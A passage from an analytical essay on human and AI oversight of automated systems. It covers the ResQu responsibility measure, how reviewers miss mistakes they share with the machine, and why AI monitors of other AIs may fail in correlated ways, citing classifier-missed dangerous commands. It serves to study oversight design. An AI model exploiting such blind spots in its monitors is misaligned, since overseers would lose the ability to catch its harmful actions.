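Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, come closer to measuring control. They distinguish a person's role responsibility, which covers the duties others hold them to, from their causal responsibility, which is how much they actually contribute to the outcome. They measure the second with information theory:

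human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the outcome, such as whether a weapon fires, and *Y* is the machine's classification of the object. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. If the classification is enough to predict whether the weapon fires, the human share is zero.

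Suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets, and an operator makes the final decision on every object. The operator is equally likely to overrule either label.

| How often the operator departs from the machine's label | *H*(*Z* \| *Y*) in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.011 | 1% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Half the time | 1 | 100% |

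In the second row, a person is in the loop for every shot, yet the person's share in the outcome is about 1%.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon whose operator always makes the final decision. The operator and the machine observe different features of each object, and the operator combines the two sources of information optimally. The human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. The result is the same whether the operator must approve each shot or only has the chance to stop it, because the model ignores time pressure.

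A sensible person relies more on a better machine, so this operator's share falls even though they are never tired, biased or inattentive. The exception is an operator whose values differ from the designers'. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the share rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% if operator and designers weigh the harm from mistakes very differently. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and may expose operators to blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

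In the last row of the table, the operator departs from the label half the time and scores 100%, because the machine's label no longer predicts the operator's choice. This operator has full influence but no useful control, since they might as well be tossing a coin. An operator who carefully checks a machine that never makes a mistake would always agree with it and score zero, even though they would have stopped a mistake if there had been one. The share measures how much a person changes what happens in practice, so it is a good way to expose a token human in the loop but a poor way to decide whether someone is in control.

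### When people and machines make the same mistakes

In the review inequality, *h* is the share of this machine's bad actions that the reviewer catches. The reviewer's record of catching other mistakes is a poor guide to *h* if the reviewer and the machine tend to err in the same cases.

Suppose a machine makes 20 mistakes in 100 actions. Ten are obvious, and the reviewer catches 95% of them. The other ten look right, and the reviewer catches 20%. The reviewer catches 11.5 of the 20 on average, so *h* is about 58%. Developers then fix nine of the ten obvious mistakes. The machine now makes only 11 mistakes, but the reviewer catches only about 3 of them, so *h* falls to 27% even though the reviewer's skill has not changed. An employer who still relied on the old figure would expect the reviewer to prevent about twice as much harm as they do.

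Using another AI as the reviewer may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the chance agreement expected from their higher accuracy. A second AI reviewer may therefore miss many of the same bad actions as the first.

The same problem can arise when a person checks what an AI reviewer has let through. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier missed. Suppose a person caught that share of the missed commands and blocked 3% of the good ones. Using the earlier values (a loss of 10 for blocking a good command and 1,000 for running a bad one), this person would prevent about 0.06 of harm per command but block about 0.30 of useful work. Adding the person as a second check would therefore do more harm than good, even though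 the person would be worth having as the only check.

A second check is most useful when it draws on different information. In their weapon example, Douer and Meyer assume that the operator and the machine observe unrelated features of the object. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no independent information, because the software had already used the identification signal they checked.
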